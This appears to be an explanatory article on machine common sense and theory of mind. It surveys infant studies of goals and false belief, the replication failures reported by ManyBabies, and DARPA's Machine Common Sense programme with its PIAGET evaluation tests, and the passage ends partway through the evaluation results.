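# Machine common sense and AI systems that reason about other people's minds

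## What does it mean for a machine to attribute a belief or a desire?

AI research on machine common sense tries to give computers the everyday knowledge that people use without noticing. Some of that knowledge is about what other people want, what they believe, and what they will probably do next. Psychologists and philosophers have long studied how humans work these things out, and AI researchers now want robots and assistants that share a space with people to work them out too.

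Ines puts her blue cup in the cupboard over the sink and goes out. While she is away, her flatmate Paul takes the cup, drinks from it and puts it in the dishwasher. Ines comes home, fills the kettle and walks to the cupboard. Anyone who watched all this knows why she goes there and can predict that she will open the door, find the cup missing, and then search elsewhere or ask Paul.

To predict that Ines will go to the cupboard, the watcher has to keep track of what she wants, what she saw and what she believes. She wants the cup, and she saw it go into the cupboard but did not see it leave. She therefore believes, wrongly, that it is still there, and this belief and her desire for the cup together lead her to cross the room. She would have no reason to move if she didn't want the cup. If the watcher had no record of what she saw, it would expect her to go to the dishwasher, where the cup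 is.

*Common sense* is the unstated knowledge of objects, places and people that nearly every adult shares and uses. *Machine Common Sense*, which outlines a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, divides it into intuitive physics, intuitive psychology and a stock of common facts. *Intuitive psychology* concerns why others act as they do. *Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use them to explain and predict action. A *belief* is what someone takes to be the case, and it can be true or false. A *desire* is a wish for something to be the case, and it can go unmet without being mistaken. An *intention* is a commitment to doing something. If Ines wants both tea and a nap but has settled on tea, she intends to have tea. An *agent* is anything that acts to reach goals, including a person, an animal or an animated shape on a screen,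 and an artificial agent is called an *AI agent*. The *observer* is the person or machine that watches an agent and infers its mental states.

### Keeping belief apart from the world

The phrase "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferring them lets an individual make predictions. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage struggling to reach bananas. They froze the last five seconds and let her choose between two photographs, one of which showed the man doing what would solve the problem. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. She also handled problems unrelated to food. For an actor shivering beside a heater that wasn't working, she picked a burning paper wick over an unlit one and a burnt-out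 one.

Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah attributed to the man both a purpose and knowledge of how to achieve it. They also described a rival explanation, which they called empathy, in which Sarah understands what the man wants, puts herself in his place and picks what she would do. This requires her to attribute a purpose to him, but not knowledge. To separate the two explanations, they changed the actor. When the actor was Keith, her favourite trainer, Sarah chose the good outcome eight times out of eight. When it was Bill, for whom she showed no affection, she chose it twice out of eight and otherwise preferred a bad outcome, such as Bill falling over the box. Premack and Woodruff counted this against empathy, since her choices depended on who the actor was. But it is weak evidence that she attributed knowledge, because a preference for seeing Bill fall over reveals very little about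 what she thinks he knows. In a more direct test, a woman and a four-year-old girl faced the same six tasks, and Sarah picked correct solutions equally often for both. This was uninformative because, as the experimenters realised afterwards, children of about that age can do all six.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett and several other commentators saw a deeper difficulty. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) explains that an observer can correctly predict what someone will do just by looking at the world. If the chocolate is in the basket and somebody wants chocolate, the observer can predict, without considering what that person believes, that they will go to the basket. Likewise, in the kitchen, an observer who works by the rule "people go to where the thing they want is" will predict Ines perfectly on every day that Paul leaves her cup alone. That observer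 has a notion of desire but assumes that everyone else sees the world as it does. An observer who considers beliefs and one who doesn't will make different predictions only when the agent has a *false belief*, one that does not match the world.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this reasoning into an experiment for children in 1983. Two years later, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified it into the Sally-Anne test, now the standard form. Sally puts a chocolate in her basket and leaves. Anne moves it to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look. Leslie (2000) points out that the right answer depends on both Sally's desire for the chocolate and her belief about where it is. Four-year-olds tend to say the basket, which is correct, while younger children tend to say the box. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science,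 children all over the world go from consistently wrong to consistently right, typically in the preschool years. Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed thirty years of research on chimpanzees and found solid evidence that they understand what others want, see and know, but none that they understand false beliefs.

Bloom and German argue that the Sally-Anne test shows less than its fame suggests. To pass, a child has to follow a story, remember two locations and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should. Three-year-olds also fail a parallel task about an out-of-date photograph, in which nobody believes anything false, so their trouble may not be with belief. Children also show some grasp of other minds well before they pass the test. Two-year-olds asking a parent for a toy on a high shelf name it and point to it more often if the parent was out of the room when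 it was put there. Bloom and German conclude that success on the test is informative but failure often is not. For machines, even success should be interpreted cautiously, because the Sally-Anne story appears widely in the text from which language models learn.

Dennett had not wanted the test to be an interview. The notes to a podcast conversation with him, Neurodiving's *An Intellectualist Fossil*, trace his idea to a puppet show he watched in 1964. In his example, Punch throws around a box that he thinks has Judy inside, and the children, who saw her slip out, squeal because they know what is coming. Moll, Khalulyan and Moffett (2016), in *2.5-Year-Olds Express Suspense When Others Approach Reality With False Expectations*, built a test on this kind of reaction. A puppet returned for an object that another puppet had accidentally spoiled, and raters who could not see the show looked for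 bitten lips, smirks and furrowed brows in the children. The children showed tension in 44% of trials when the returning puppet had a false belief and in 6% when it had watched the accident. The effect is somewhat fragile, since in an earlier version with a malicious culprit the children were about equally tense either way, perhaps out of sympathy for the victim. Still, children seem able to register a false belief long before they can answer a question about it, whereas a machine might well be able to answer the question before it can register the belief.

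### Theory, simulation and stance

Researchers largely agree that people attribute beliefs and desires, but they disagree a great deal about how people do it. The disagreement matters for machines because, under each account, we would have to find something different in a machine, beyond good predictions, before agreeing that it understands anyone.

On the *theory* account, an observer applies general principles about minds to the case at hand. For example, people who see a thing put somewhere believe it is there until they learn otherwise, and people who want a thing go where they believe it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), the observer must at least represent attitudes such as belief and desire, represent their contents (that the cup is in the cupboard), and understand how the attitudes relate to one another. Some supporters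 think humans inherit a mental module for this, while others think each child works the theory out from evidence, much as a scientist would. This account doesn't rule out a machine, but the machine would have to contain the principles in some usable form. A system that had memorised a great many kitchens might predict that Ines will go to the cupboard without representing any belief.

An old complaint against this account is that nobody has said what sort of object such a theory is, or how one finite set of principles could cover chess, gossip and lost cups. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, propose that it is like a small programming language with "knows", "wants" and "thinks" among its built-in words. The observer uses the language to write a short program for each new situation. Details such as Ines, Paul and the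 dishwasher belong to the program, and the theory is only the language. A three-year-old who cannot represent false beliefs would then have a different, more limited language. This is a proposal about how to describe the mind and not yet a finding about it, but it suggests checking whether a machine has a notion of belief that it can reuse for any agent and any content.

The *simulation* account, whose modern form dates from two 1986 papers, one by Robert Gordon and one by Jane Heal, does without most of the principles. To guess an opponent's next move, a chess player imagines having the opponent's position and goals, uses her own decision-making to choose a move, and attributes that choice to the opponent. In the kitchen, the observer pretends to want the cup and to have last seen it in the cupboard, and finds that she would go to the cupboard. The hard part is keeping her own knowledge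 that the cup is in the dishwasher out of the pretence.

A robot that already plans its own errands could do something similar by running its planner on Ines's goal and beliefs. Whether this would be simulation in the philosophers' sense depends on how simulation is defined. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), Susan Hurley argued that simulating means reusing the mechanism one uses for oneself. A program that worked out Ines's decision from a stored description of human decision-making would be applying a theory, however lifelike the result. So on this account, understanding requires the machine to make decisions of its own, and to make them enough like we do that its simulation gives the right answer.

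Dennett's *intentional stance* sets a less demanding standard for attributing beliefs and desires. One can predict a thing's behaviour from its physics, from what its designer built it to do, or by treating it as a rational agent and working out what it would sensibly do given the beliefs and desires it ought to have. The third approach is the intentional stance. For Dennett, beliefs are about as real as centres of gravity. They are useful for calculation and correspond to real patterns, but they are not objects that one might find inside a head. He imagined a Martian who predicts human movements from physics alone and is astonished when an Earthling gets the same results by reasoning about wants and beliefs. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces the passage in which Dennett describes patterns in human affairs that absorb physical variation. For example, Ines may go round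 the table or squeeze past Paul, but she ends up at the cupboard either way.

If Dennett is right, a machine that reliably predicts and explains people by using such patterns is doing what people do, and there is no further fact about whether it *really* understands. This standard is low, but accurate prediction alone doesn't meet it. The Martian predicts Ines perfectly without attributing any beliefs or desires to her. Prediction alone is not enough on the other two accounts either, and at least one practical test fits all three: changing only what the agent believes and seeing whether the machine's prediction changes in the right way, preferably in a scene unlike any it has processed before.

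### Writing common sense down

Taken literally, the theory account implies that engineers should find the principles and program them into a machine. AI research on common sense began in roughly this way. In *Programs with Common Sense*, a paper from the late 1950s, John McCarthy proposed a program that would store its knowledge as sentences of formal logic and deduce what to do. In his example, a man at his desk wants to be at the airport. From premises about where the desk, the car and the airport are, and about when one can walk and drive, the program concludes that he should walk to the car and drive. When McCarthy presented the paper, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that the conclusion did not follow. He asked whether a taxi might be cheaper, or whether the man might cancel his flight.

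In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a general form of this trouble, which they called the frame problem. A logical account of an action has to state what the action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. For example, they had to add a separate assumption that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. Later logics helped by allowing default conclusions that new facts could overturn, but people still had to write the defaults.

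Douglas Lenat decided that common sense had to be written down by hand. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project in Texas whose staff entered millions of assertions over the following decades. Others looked for cheaper ways to collect facts. Open Mind Common Sense, at MIT, invited volunteers on the web to type in everyday facts, and NELL, at Carnegie Mellon University, extracted facts from web pages automatically. But people seldom write down what everybody knows, so the most basic facts are often the rarest in text.

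The kitchen example shows why hand-written rules were brittle. "People look for a thing where they left it" is a reasonable rule, unless they saw somebody move it, or Paul sent a message, or they can hear the dishwasher running and know Paul's habits, and each of these exceptions has its own exceptions. A system of such rules works on the cases its designers had in mind but can go badly wrong on similar ones. DARPA says common sense is hard to articulate and encode because it is both obscure and pervasive. Large language models have since picked up a great deal of this knowledge from text without hand-written rules, so the open question is now how to use the facts in a particular scene rather than how to store them.

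### What a room adds to a story

In the Sally-Anne story, the narrator picks out the relevant events, telling the child that Sally left and that Anne then moved the chocolate. A robot watching a kitchen through a camera gets positions and movements without a narrator, and has to work out which of them bear on what Ines believes.

To attribute a belief about the dishwasher to Ines, a machine needs to know whether she could see it from the hall, whether its door was open, and whether she was facing it. In *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI*, a review from the Chinese company ZTE, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a machine's model of the physical world as the anchor for its model of people's minds, since people form and update their beliefs by perceiving their surroundings. An observer that gets the geometry wrong will get the beliefs wrong. They also criticize most existing tests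 of theory of mind for using static text, which leaves out the step from physical surroundings to beliefs.

What an observer can infer from an action depends on the obstacles and effort involved. Ines's detour round the table reveals quite a lot about her wishes if the direct path is clear, but nothing if the table blocks it. If she passes a clean mug on the counter to reach the cupboard, she probably wants a particular cup in there. In the banana experiment, Sarah the chimpanzee may have understood the man's goal but misjudged the effort he needed to reach it. All three of her errors came on the problem in which he had to unload heavy cement blocks from a box before moving it. Premack and Woodruff suspected that an animal as strong as Sarah would not see the need to unload them.

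Chandra and colleagues would not count that as a gap in theory of mind, because in their view the knowledge that walls are solid belongs to intuitive physics and theory of mind only uses it. The distinction is useful for diagnosis, because a machine can fail in the kitchen if it lacks either one, and its wrong prediction may look the same in both cases.

Ines's beliefs also change as she moves, whereas a written test usually has one question about one moment. Once she has opened the cupboard and seen the gap, she no longer believes the cup is there, and a robot meant to help her has perhaps a second or two to detect the change before she starts on the next shelf.

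## What do infants understand about other people's actions?

Babies cannot say what they expect another person to do, so psychologists who study intuitive psychology in the first two years of life rely on behaviour that needs no words, mostly where infants look and for how long. AI researchers follow this work because infants can do a good deal with very little experience. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, suggest that a machine meant to think as flexibly as a human adult might need to begin with the same few abstract expectations that infants have.

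### How looking time works as a measure

*Violation of expectation* is a test that reads an observer's expectations from its surprise. With infants, the sign of surprise is longer looking.

The test begins with familiarization. The infant sits on a parent's lap and watches an agent do much the same thing several times, such as going around a wall to reach a ball. Some laboratories repeat the event until the infant's attention falls to a preset level, which they call habituation. The experimenter then changes the scene, perhaps by removing the wall, and shows two test events. In the expected event, the agent goes straight to the ball. In the unexpected event, it takes the old detour even though it no longer needs to. Stojnić and colleagues left the last frame of each video on the screen for up to a minute, or until the infant had looked away for two seconds in a row. The parents kept their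 eyes closed, and the person timing the looks did not know which event was playing.

Infants often look longer at things that are new to them. Here the straight path is new and the detour is familiar, so infants who responded only to how the movement looked should look longer at the straight path. If they look longer at the detour instead, they probably had some expectation about what the agent would do once the wall was gone.

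Looking times are hard to interpret. Longer looking might reflect surprise, but McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, point out that it might equally reflect interest, confusion or preference, and that most tasks cannot distinguish these. Their paper reviews the first decade of ManyBabies, a consortium of more than 800 researchers who run the same infant study in many laboratories at once. Infants also sometimes prefer what is familiar, and according to the protocol for *ManyBabies 5*, nobody understands very well what determines whether they will prefer the familiar or the new. Some outcomes also attract attention for reasons unrelated to what is being tested. *Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction* reports a set of experiments on whether infants expect one person to act coherently. Infants in the baseline condition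 looked longer at an outcome with two people than at one with a single person, so the evidence about their expectations came only from comparing this condition with another in which infants had seen contrary goals.

Even a clear result is a difference between group averages, so it doesn't measure what any one baby understands. It also shows only that the infants found an event odd after seeing it, which doesn't establish that they had predicted something else beforehand.

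### Goals, obstacles and effort

Amanda Woodward (1998), in *Infants Selectively Encode the Goal Object of an Actor's Reach*, sat infants in front of a small stage with two toys on it. An actor repeatedly reached in and grasped the same toy until the infants lost interest. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions, and the actor reached either along a new path to the same toy or along the old path to the other toy. Nine-month-olds looked longer when she grasped the other toy, so they seem to have understood her reach as aimed at the toy rather than the location. Six-month-olds did the same, and five-month-olds showed a weaker version of the effect. The effect disappeared when an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy instead.

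The detour experiment comes from *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995). Twelve-month-olds watched an animated small circle jump over a block to reach a large circle. After the block was removed, they looked longer when the small circle jumped as before than when it travelled in a straight line. A control group, which had seen the same jumps with the block out of the way, looked about equally long at both test events. This shows that infants don't simply find jumping odd. The infants apparently expected the circle to take the shortest available path, but only if it had behaved sensibly before.

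An observer who expects efficient action can also infer the surroundings from the action. Csibra, Bíró and colleagues (2003), in *One-Year-Old Infants Use Teleological Representations of Actions Productively*, used a screen to hide the ground beneath the jump. When they removed the screen, twelve-month-olds looked longer if there was nothing behind it than if there was an obstacle, but nine-month-olds did not. Similarly, an adult who sees Ines take a high step behind the kitchen counter guesses that there is something on the floor.

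Effort carries information about desire as well. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-Month-Old Infants Infer the Value of Goals From the Costs of Actions*, showed infants an agent that would jump a low barrier to reach one target but refused a medium one. For another target it jumped the medium barrier and refused only a high one. If the agent weighs what a target is worth to it against what the jump costs, then

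value of the first target < cost of the medium jump ≤ value of the second target,

and so the agent should prefer the second. At test both targets were available with no barrier in the way, and the ten-month-olds looked longer when the agent chose the first. The agent had reached each target equally often, so counting its successes would not have given the answer. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the steepness of a ramp or the width of a gap, which suggests that the infants were using something like effort in general and not the height of a wall.

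Each of these results came from a single laboratory, mostly with small groups of infants, but later studies have found the expectations about goal objects and efficient paths fairly consistently. Stojnić and colleagues found both in 11-month-olds who watched simple shapes over Zoom.

The results differ in how much understanding of minds they require of infants. Gergely and Csibra took their title from Dennett, but they later defended an account in which infants need not attribute mental states to anyone. Infants only relate an action to its end state and to the obstacles in the way, all of which are present in the scene. Liu and colleagues' result is harder to describe without something like desire, since how much an agent wants a target is not visible. None of the results requires infants to attribute beliefs, because the agent and the infant always have the same facts available.

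### The dispute over false belief

*Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?* (Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon, 2005) tested whether infants expect people to act on their beliefs even when those beliefs are false. Infants watched a woman hide a toy slice of watermelon in one of two boxes. The toy then changed boxes, in some conditions while she was watching and in others while she was not. Infants looked longer when she reached into a box other than the one where she had last seen the toy. If the toy had moved without her seeing, they looked longer when she reached for its actual location. Children do not usually pass the Sally-Anne test until about four, so the finding seemed to show that they understand false beliefs more than two years earlier.

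Supporting results soon followed, many from a different measure, anticipatory looking, which records where a viewer looks *before* the agent acts. Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007) reported that two-year-olds looked ahead to the place where an agent falsely believed an object to be. Later studies reported the same of great apes, although Call and Tomasello had found no evidence in 2008 that apes understand false beliefs. More recently, *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) tested which of two agents toddlers preferred after each agent opened a box for a protagonist who wanted a particular toy. If the agents had seen the toy change boxes, toddlers preferred the one who opened the box with the toy in it. If the agents had missed the move, toddlers preferred the one who opened the toy's original box, presumably because that agent had meant to help.

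Then attempts to replicate these findings began to fail. Zimmer (2025) reviews them in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, a dissertation that includes the full manuscript of a ManyBabies study. In 2018 Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy counted 65 published and unpublished attempts, using various methods, and fewer than half succeeded completely. Two laboratories tried to replicate Southgate's experiment with a large sample and the help of some of the original authors, but failed. In several studies, many participants did not look ahead to the agent's goal even in the familiarization trials, where nobody in the scene had a false belief.

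The successes also have a simpler possible explanation. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) note that participants could pass some of these tasks by tracking only whether an agent knows or does not know something. An infant in Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment might expect anyone who missed the move to go to the wrong place. That infant would look longer when the woman went to the right place, without representing what she believed.

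The ManyBabies study by Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, returned to this simpler ability and tested only whether viewers distinguish an agent who knows from one who does not. The team included researchers from several sides of the dispute, among them Baillargeon, Woodward and Josef Perner, who had helped devise the original false-belief task. In their animation, a bear chases a mouse. The mouse runs through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y and hides in a box at one of its two exits, and the bear follows it into the tunnel. While the bear is inside, the researchers record which exit the viewer looks at. After four rounds, the mouse hides in one box and then moves to the other. The bear either watches the move or has left through a back door and turned away, so that it sees neither hiding place. A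 viewer who tracks what the bear saw should look more at the mouse's exit when the bear knows where the mouse is.

The 703 adults looked more at the mouse's exit when the bear knew than when it didn't. In the model reported by Zimmer, they spent about 58% of their time looking at either exit on the mouse's exit when the bear knew, and 38% when it didn't. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, showed the opposite pattern, with about 56% when the bear knew and 66% when it didn't. Age within the toddler group made no clear difference, and the toddlers who had anticipated well in the earlier rounds didn't show the adult pattern either.

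Nobody has a good explanation yet, but the researchers offer three guesses for later experiments to test. As the mouse changed boxes, toddlers switched their gaze between the two animals roughly half as often as adults did, so they may have missed what the bear was watching. The delay before the test was also a little longer in the condition where the bear was ignorant, so toddlers may have forgotten the first hiding place. A more generous possibility is that toddlers took the chase for a friendly game and looked at the mouse's exit because they expected the mouse to give the lost bear a hint.

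This study removes some of the support for Onishi and Baillargeon's finding but does not refute it, since it involved no false beliefs and recorded where toddlers looked before the action instead of how long they looked afterwards. Toddlers did not show, in the predicted form, an ability that nearly every account treats as easier than understanding false beliefs, even though the cartoon had already got them to anticipate goals. The study tested several hundred toddlers, so a small sample does not explain the result.

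Psychologists interpret these findings differently. Kaltefleiter (2022) describes a continuity view on which theory of mind is present from infancy. Poulin-Dubois (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Childhood*, describes a gradual progression from understanding basic desires to understanding false beliefs. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) propose that infants and toddlers first respond appropriately to a misinformed person they are dealing with directly, and that only at preschool age can they step back and judge that the person's view is wrong. This would fit the toddlers' tension at the puppet show, and it might explain why passively watching a bear on a screen has so little effect, though the bear study was not designed to test this.

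### The preference for helpers

A claim about infants' social judgement has had similar trouble. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden character struggling up a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the infants were offered the two characters that had pushed, all twelve six-month-olds and fourteen of the sixteen ten-month-olds reached for the helper. If the infants chose it because it had helped, as Hamlin and colleagues proposed, they must have understood what the climber was trying to do, because whether a push helps or hinders depends on the climber's goal.

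ManyBabies repeated the hill experiment in 37 laboratories, and Kelsey Lucca and colleagues reported the results in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). About 49% of the infants who saw the social version chose the helper, as expected if they were choosing at random. Lucca and colleagues treat this as evidence against a preference for helpers in the hill scenario, and conclude that the effect is weaker than earlier work estimated, appears later, or does not exist. McMillan and colleagues are more cautious about the cause, and say it was hard to tell whether the result reflected the phenomenon itself, the choice of method, or some effect of the COVID-19 pandemic.

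Some evidence still supports the preference for helpers. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, used a different story, in which a puppet drops its ball and another puppet either returns it or takes it away. In an online test, 11-month-olds looked more at the puppet that always helped than at the one that always hindered. Woo and colleagues also cite meta-analyses that find the preference even when the failed replications are included. But looking is a weaker sign of approval than reaching, and a single inconsistency was enough to weaken the effect. When a puppet acted out of character in one of five episodes, the infants gave mixed results if that episode came last and showed no sign of a preference if it came first. Real people are rarely consistent, so whatever ability these results show is still far from judging character.

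### Three accounts, and what each would have an engineer build

Elizabeth Spelke attributes the early findings to *core knowledge*, a small number of abstract concepts that humans inherit and that later learning builds on. As Stojnić and colleagues summarise it, core knowledge about agents combines the concepts of causing things to happen, having goals, acting efficiently and having perceptual access to things. Two findings support her account. Infants have similar expectations about hands, balls and bare shapes, and these expectations appear early. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) found that three-month-olds, who cannot yet reach for and pick up objects, looked longer at a roundabout reach than at a direct one, but only when the hand visibly changed the object on contact.

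Baillargeon credits infants with more, arguing that they understand that mental states direct what agents do and that this understanding eventually extends to false beliefs. She attributes young children's failures on the Sally-Anne test to the kind of extra demands that Bloom and German described, which are absent when a child only watches. The failed replications threaten this account most, because it depends most on the false-belief results being real. Its defenders can reply that the bear cartoon was too complicated, and they may be right, but a theory that attributes every failure to the task becomes hard to test.

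Woodward argues that infants come to understand other people's actions by learning to act themselves, one action at a time. Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005) put Velcro mittens on three-month-olds so that toys stuck to their hands. After a few minutes of "picking up" toys, the infants responded to a change in another person's goal much as older infants do, while infants who watched before having their turn with the mittens did not. Infants of about six months also look ahead to the goal mainly for actions they can perform themselves, such as grasping. The account less easily explains infants' responses to circles that jump over blocks, since infants have never jumped over anything themselves, or the results from the three-month-olds who had no mittens.

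These accounts suggest different ways to design a machine. An engineer persuaded by Spelke would build in a few general principles, such as that agents have goals and pursue them efficiently, and let the machine learn what particular people want. Belief is not among Spelke's core concepts, so it could come later. An engineer who followed Baillargeon would want the machine to keep a separate record of what each agent believes from the start, because adding one to a finished system that assumes everyone believes the same things may be difficult. Woodward's findings suggest giving the machine a body, or at least actions and goals of its own, and letting it use them to interpret other people, which is close to what the simulation account of theory of mind would recommend. On that view, a system trained only by watching videos would lack the most important experience, that of acting on its own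 goals.

An engineer can ignore this advice, since a machine may reach adult competence by a route that no infant takes. The uncertainty is harder to avoid when infants' performance is the standard for judging a machine. A test built on Woodward's or Gergely's findings has reasonable support, and a machine that fails it lacks something that infants of about a year appear to have. Comparisons with infants can be badly misleading when the test is about knowledge and belief. Suppose a benchmark used the bear and the mouse, and gave credit for looking less at the mouse's exit when the bear is ignorant. Adults would pass, but the 521 toddlers, as a group, failed. A machine that also failed would wrongly appear less capable than a toddler.

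## What did DARPA's Machine Common Sense programme try to do, and what came of it?

In October 2018 DARPA asked researchers to build machines with the common sense of an eighteen-month-old, and planned to test them with experiments that psychologists had designed for infants. The Machine Common Sense programme was part of AI Next, a $2 billion campaign, according to Defense One's *DARPA wants AI with common sense* (2018). Its own budget was $70 million, according to C4ISRNET's *DARPA adding common sense to battlefield robots* (2022). David Gunning started the programme, and Matthew Turek and Howard Shrobe later ran it. DARPA planned to run it for four years from June 2019, but in 2022 the evaluators expected to finish in 2024.

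In its 2018 call for proposals, *Machine Common Sense (MCS)*, DARPA complained that developers still had to train or program AI separately for every situation. DARPA thought a machine with common sense could interpret what cameras and other sensors record, check whether an AI system's actions were reasonable, especially in unfamiliar situations, and apply what it already knew to new tasks without much extra training. It could also work with people, who leave most things unsaid because they expect others to know them. Shrobe gave an example in Popular Science's *Why DARPA wants its robots to think like kids*. A recipe for scrambled eggs may begin by telling the cook to put two eggs in a bowl, and even a bad cook knows to crack them first.

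Reasoning about minds matters most for working with people, but DARPA set no separate target for collaboration. It apparently expected collaboration to become easier once machines had more basic abilities.

### Learning like a child and reading like a librarian

DARPA backed two strategies at once. The first was to build a system that learns from experience, as a child does, and forms working models of objects, places and agents. The second was to build a system that reads the web, as a research librarian might, and can then answer questions about everyday life. This second system was supposed to match what an average American adult knew in 2018.

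In *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, Gunning (2018) explained why he thought reading had not yet been enough to give machines common sense. By then NELL had collected 120 million facts from web pages, each with a confidence score, but systems of this kind could rarely do more than look up an answer. Gunning suspected that they lacked concepts tied to perception and movement. People asked whether an elephant can fit through a doorway probably picture both, but a machine that has only stored sentences has nothing to picture. This was a reason to build a system that learns from experience, as a child does. Gunning also thought it was worth trying again to build one that learns by reading, like a librarian, because neural networks had become much better at extracting knowledge from text and images.

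The call divided the work into three technical areas. Teams in the first built the childlike systems and had to include both developmental psychologists and AI researchers. DARPA let them choose their methods, from building in a lot of knowledge to learning everything from scratch, so a team could side with either Spelke or Woodward about how infants come to understand agents. DARPA also offered to pay for new infant experiments where a system's design depended on the results. Oregon State University's *OSU receives nearly $9 million to make machines learn like toddlers* (2020) announced one team, which combined a machine-learning researcher, a roboticist and Karen Adolph, a behavioural psychologist at New York University.

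The second area covered the tests for these systems. DARPA planned a single award for it and wanted a formal evaluation every six months. Separating the builders from the examiners was sensible, because a team that writes its own test can easily write one that its system will pass. The third area was the web-reading system. Its teams didn't need psychologists, and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, supplied their tests.

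### What would have counted as success

The call drew on the theory of core knowledge and listed six domains in which infants have early abilities. DARPA chose objects, agents and places, and left out number, geometry and the social world. The choice is a little awkward for anyone interested in theory of mind, which the call placed in the social world, although it also described knowledge of agents as the foundation for theory of mind.

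A chart in Gunning's paper shows what this meant in practice, listing eleven abilities concerning agents and the infant studies behind them. Infants learn, for example, that agents have goals, act efficiently and can move objects. They judge how much effort an agent is making, tell helping from hindering, and understand what an agent can or cannot see. The last ability listed is helping someone who obviously needs help.

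The chart does not include false belief. This was perhaps lucky, since the infant studies of false belief have replicated badly, but it limits what a perfect score would have meant. A machine with such a score might predict that Ines does not know where her cup is, without predicting that she will go to the cupboard in particular.

The chart cites Kiley Hamlin's work for three of the eleven abilities, including distinguishing helping from hindering. ManyBabies later failed to reproduce her best-known result. DARPA advised readers to imagine error bars on the chart, but only for the ages at which abilities appear and for how psychologists divide them up. Its call did not allow for the possibility that infants lack one of the abilities.

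DARPA wanted each ability tested at three levels. At the level of *prediction*, a machine watches a scene and produces a surprise signal, which evaluators compare with infants' looking times in the same kind of violation-of-expectation test. At the level of *experience learning*, the scene introduces a new object, agent or place and the machine has to learn its properties. For an agent, this might mean learning which of two toys it prefers. At the level of *problem solving*, the machine has to complete a task. The targets rose each year:

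| Year | Prediction | Experience learning | Problem solving | Allen Institute questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | none | none | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 30% | none | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% for objects, 50% for agents and places | 50% | 80% |

The first three columns of percentages give the share of abilities on which evaluators judged that a machine matched human performance, not the share of correct answers. The lower figure for agents in the fourth year suggests that DARPA expected agents to be harder than objects. If the evaluators had kept Gunning's eleven abilities, a system could have met the experience-learning target for agents by matching humans on only six of them, and those six need not have included what agents can see. DARPA said it did not intend to base funding decisions mainly on these numbers.

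### How the evaluators tested the machines

Moore, Oakes and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence*, describe the tests they built with engineers at the contractor CACI. They called the collection PIAGET, an acronym chosen to match the name of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. Moore and two of his co-authors are university psychologists, and they wanted the tests to work like controlled experiments.

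The evaluators' first problem was that a neural network trained on thousands of scenes just like the test may only have memorised what such scenes look like. A baby who looks longer at an impossible event in a laboratory, by contrast, is applying what it learned about objects at home. To limit memorisation, the evaluators gave the teams a program that generated only plausible practice scenes and left out some of the shapes, sizes and kinds of movement that would appear in the test. The teams could use any other training data they liked.

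The second problem was finding out why a machine failed. An overall score cannot show this, so the evaluators varied several features of a scene independently and tested every combination. Psychologists call this a factorial design, and Moore and colleagues call theirs "hypercubes". Their test of object permanence, the understanding that hidden things still exist, has three features with three settings each. The object was available for training, has a new size, or has a new shape. It behaves normally, vanishes from where it should be, or appears where it shouldn't. It slides across the scene, slides nearer or farther away, or is tossed in. This gives 27 combinations. The evaluators made fifty versions of the set with different walls, floors and screens so that these irrelevant details would not decide the result.

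If a machine does well on everything except objects that move nearer or farther away, it probably has trouble judging depth, and its grasp of object permanence may be fine. The same method could separate a machine's mistakes about what Ines wants from its mistakes about what she can see.

The software also controlled how much visual information a machine received. According to Next Century Corporation's *Machine Common Sense Python API to Unity 3D Simulation Environment*, which documents an early version, one setting supplied the distance to every point in view and a coloured outline for each object. The colours changed at random from one moment to the next, so the machine still had to keep track of which object was which. In tests that involved only watching, the machine finished by classifying the scene and stating its confidence.

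Moore and colleagues report results from a test of whether machines expect objects to move along continuous paths. In half of the scenes, an object passes behind one screen and then another. It should be visible in the gap between them, but in the implausible version it isn't. The other half have no screens, and in the implausible version the object briefly disappears. On average, the systems judged plausible scenes better when nothing hid the object. They also did better when objects moved in a straight line than when they were tossed in an arc. Some systems handled unfamiliar objects better than others did.

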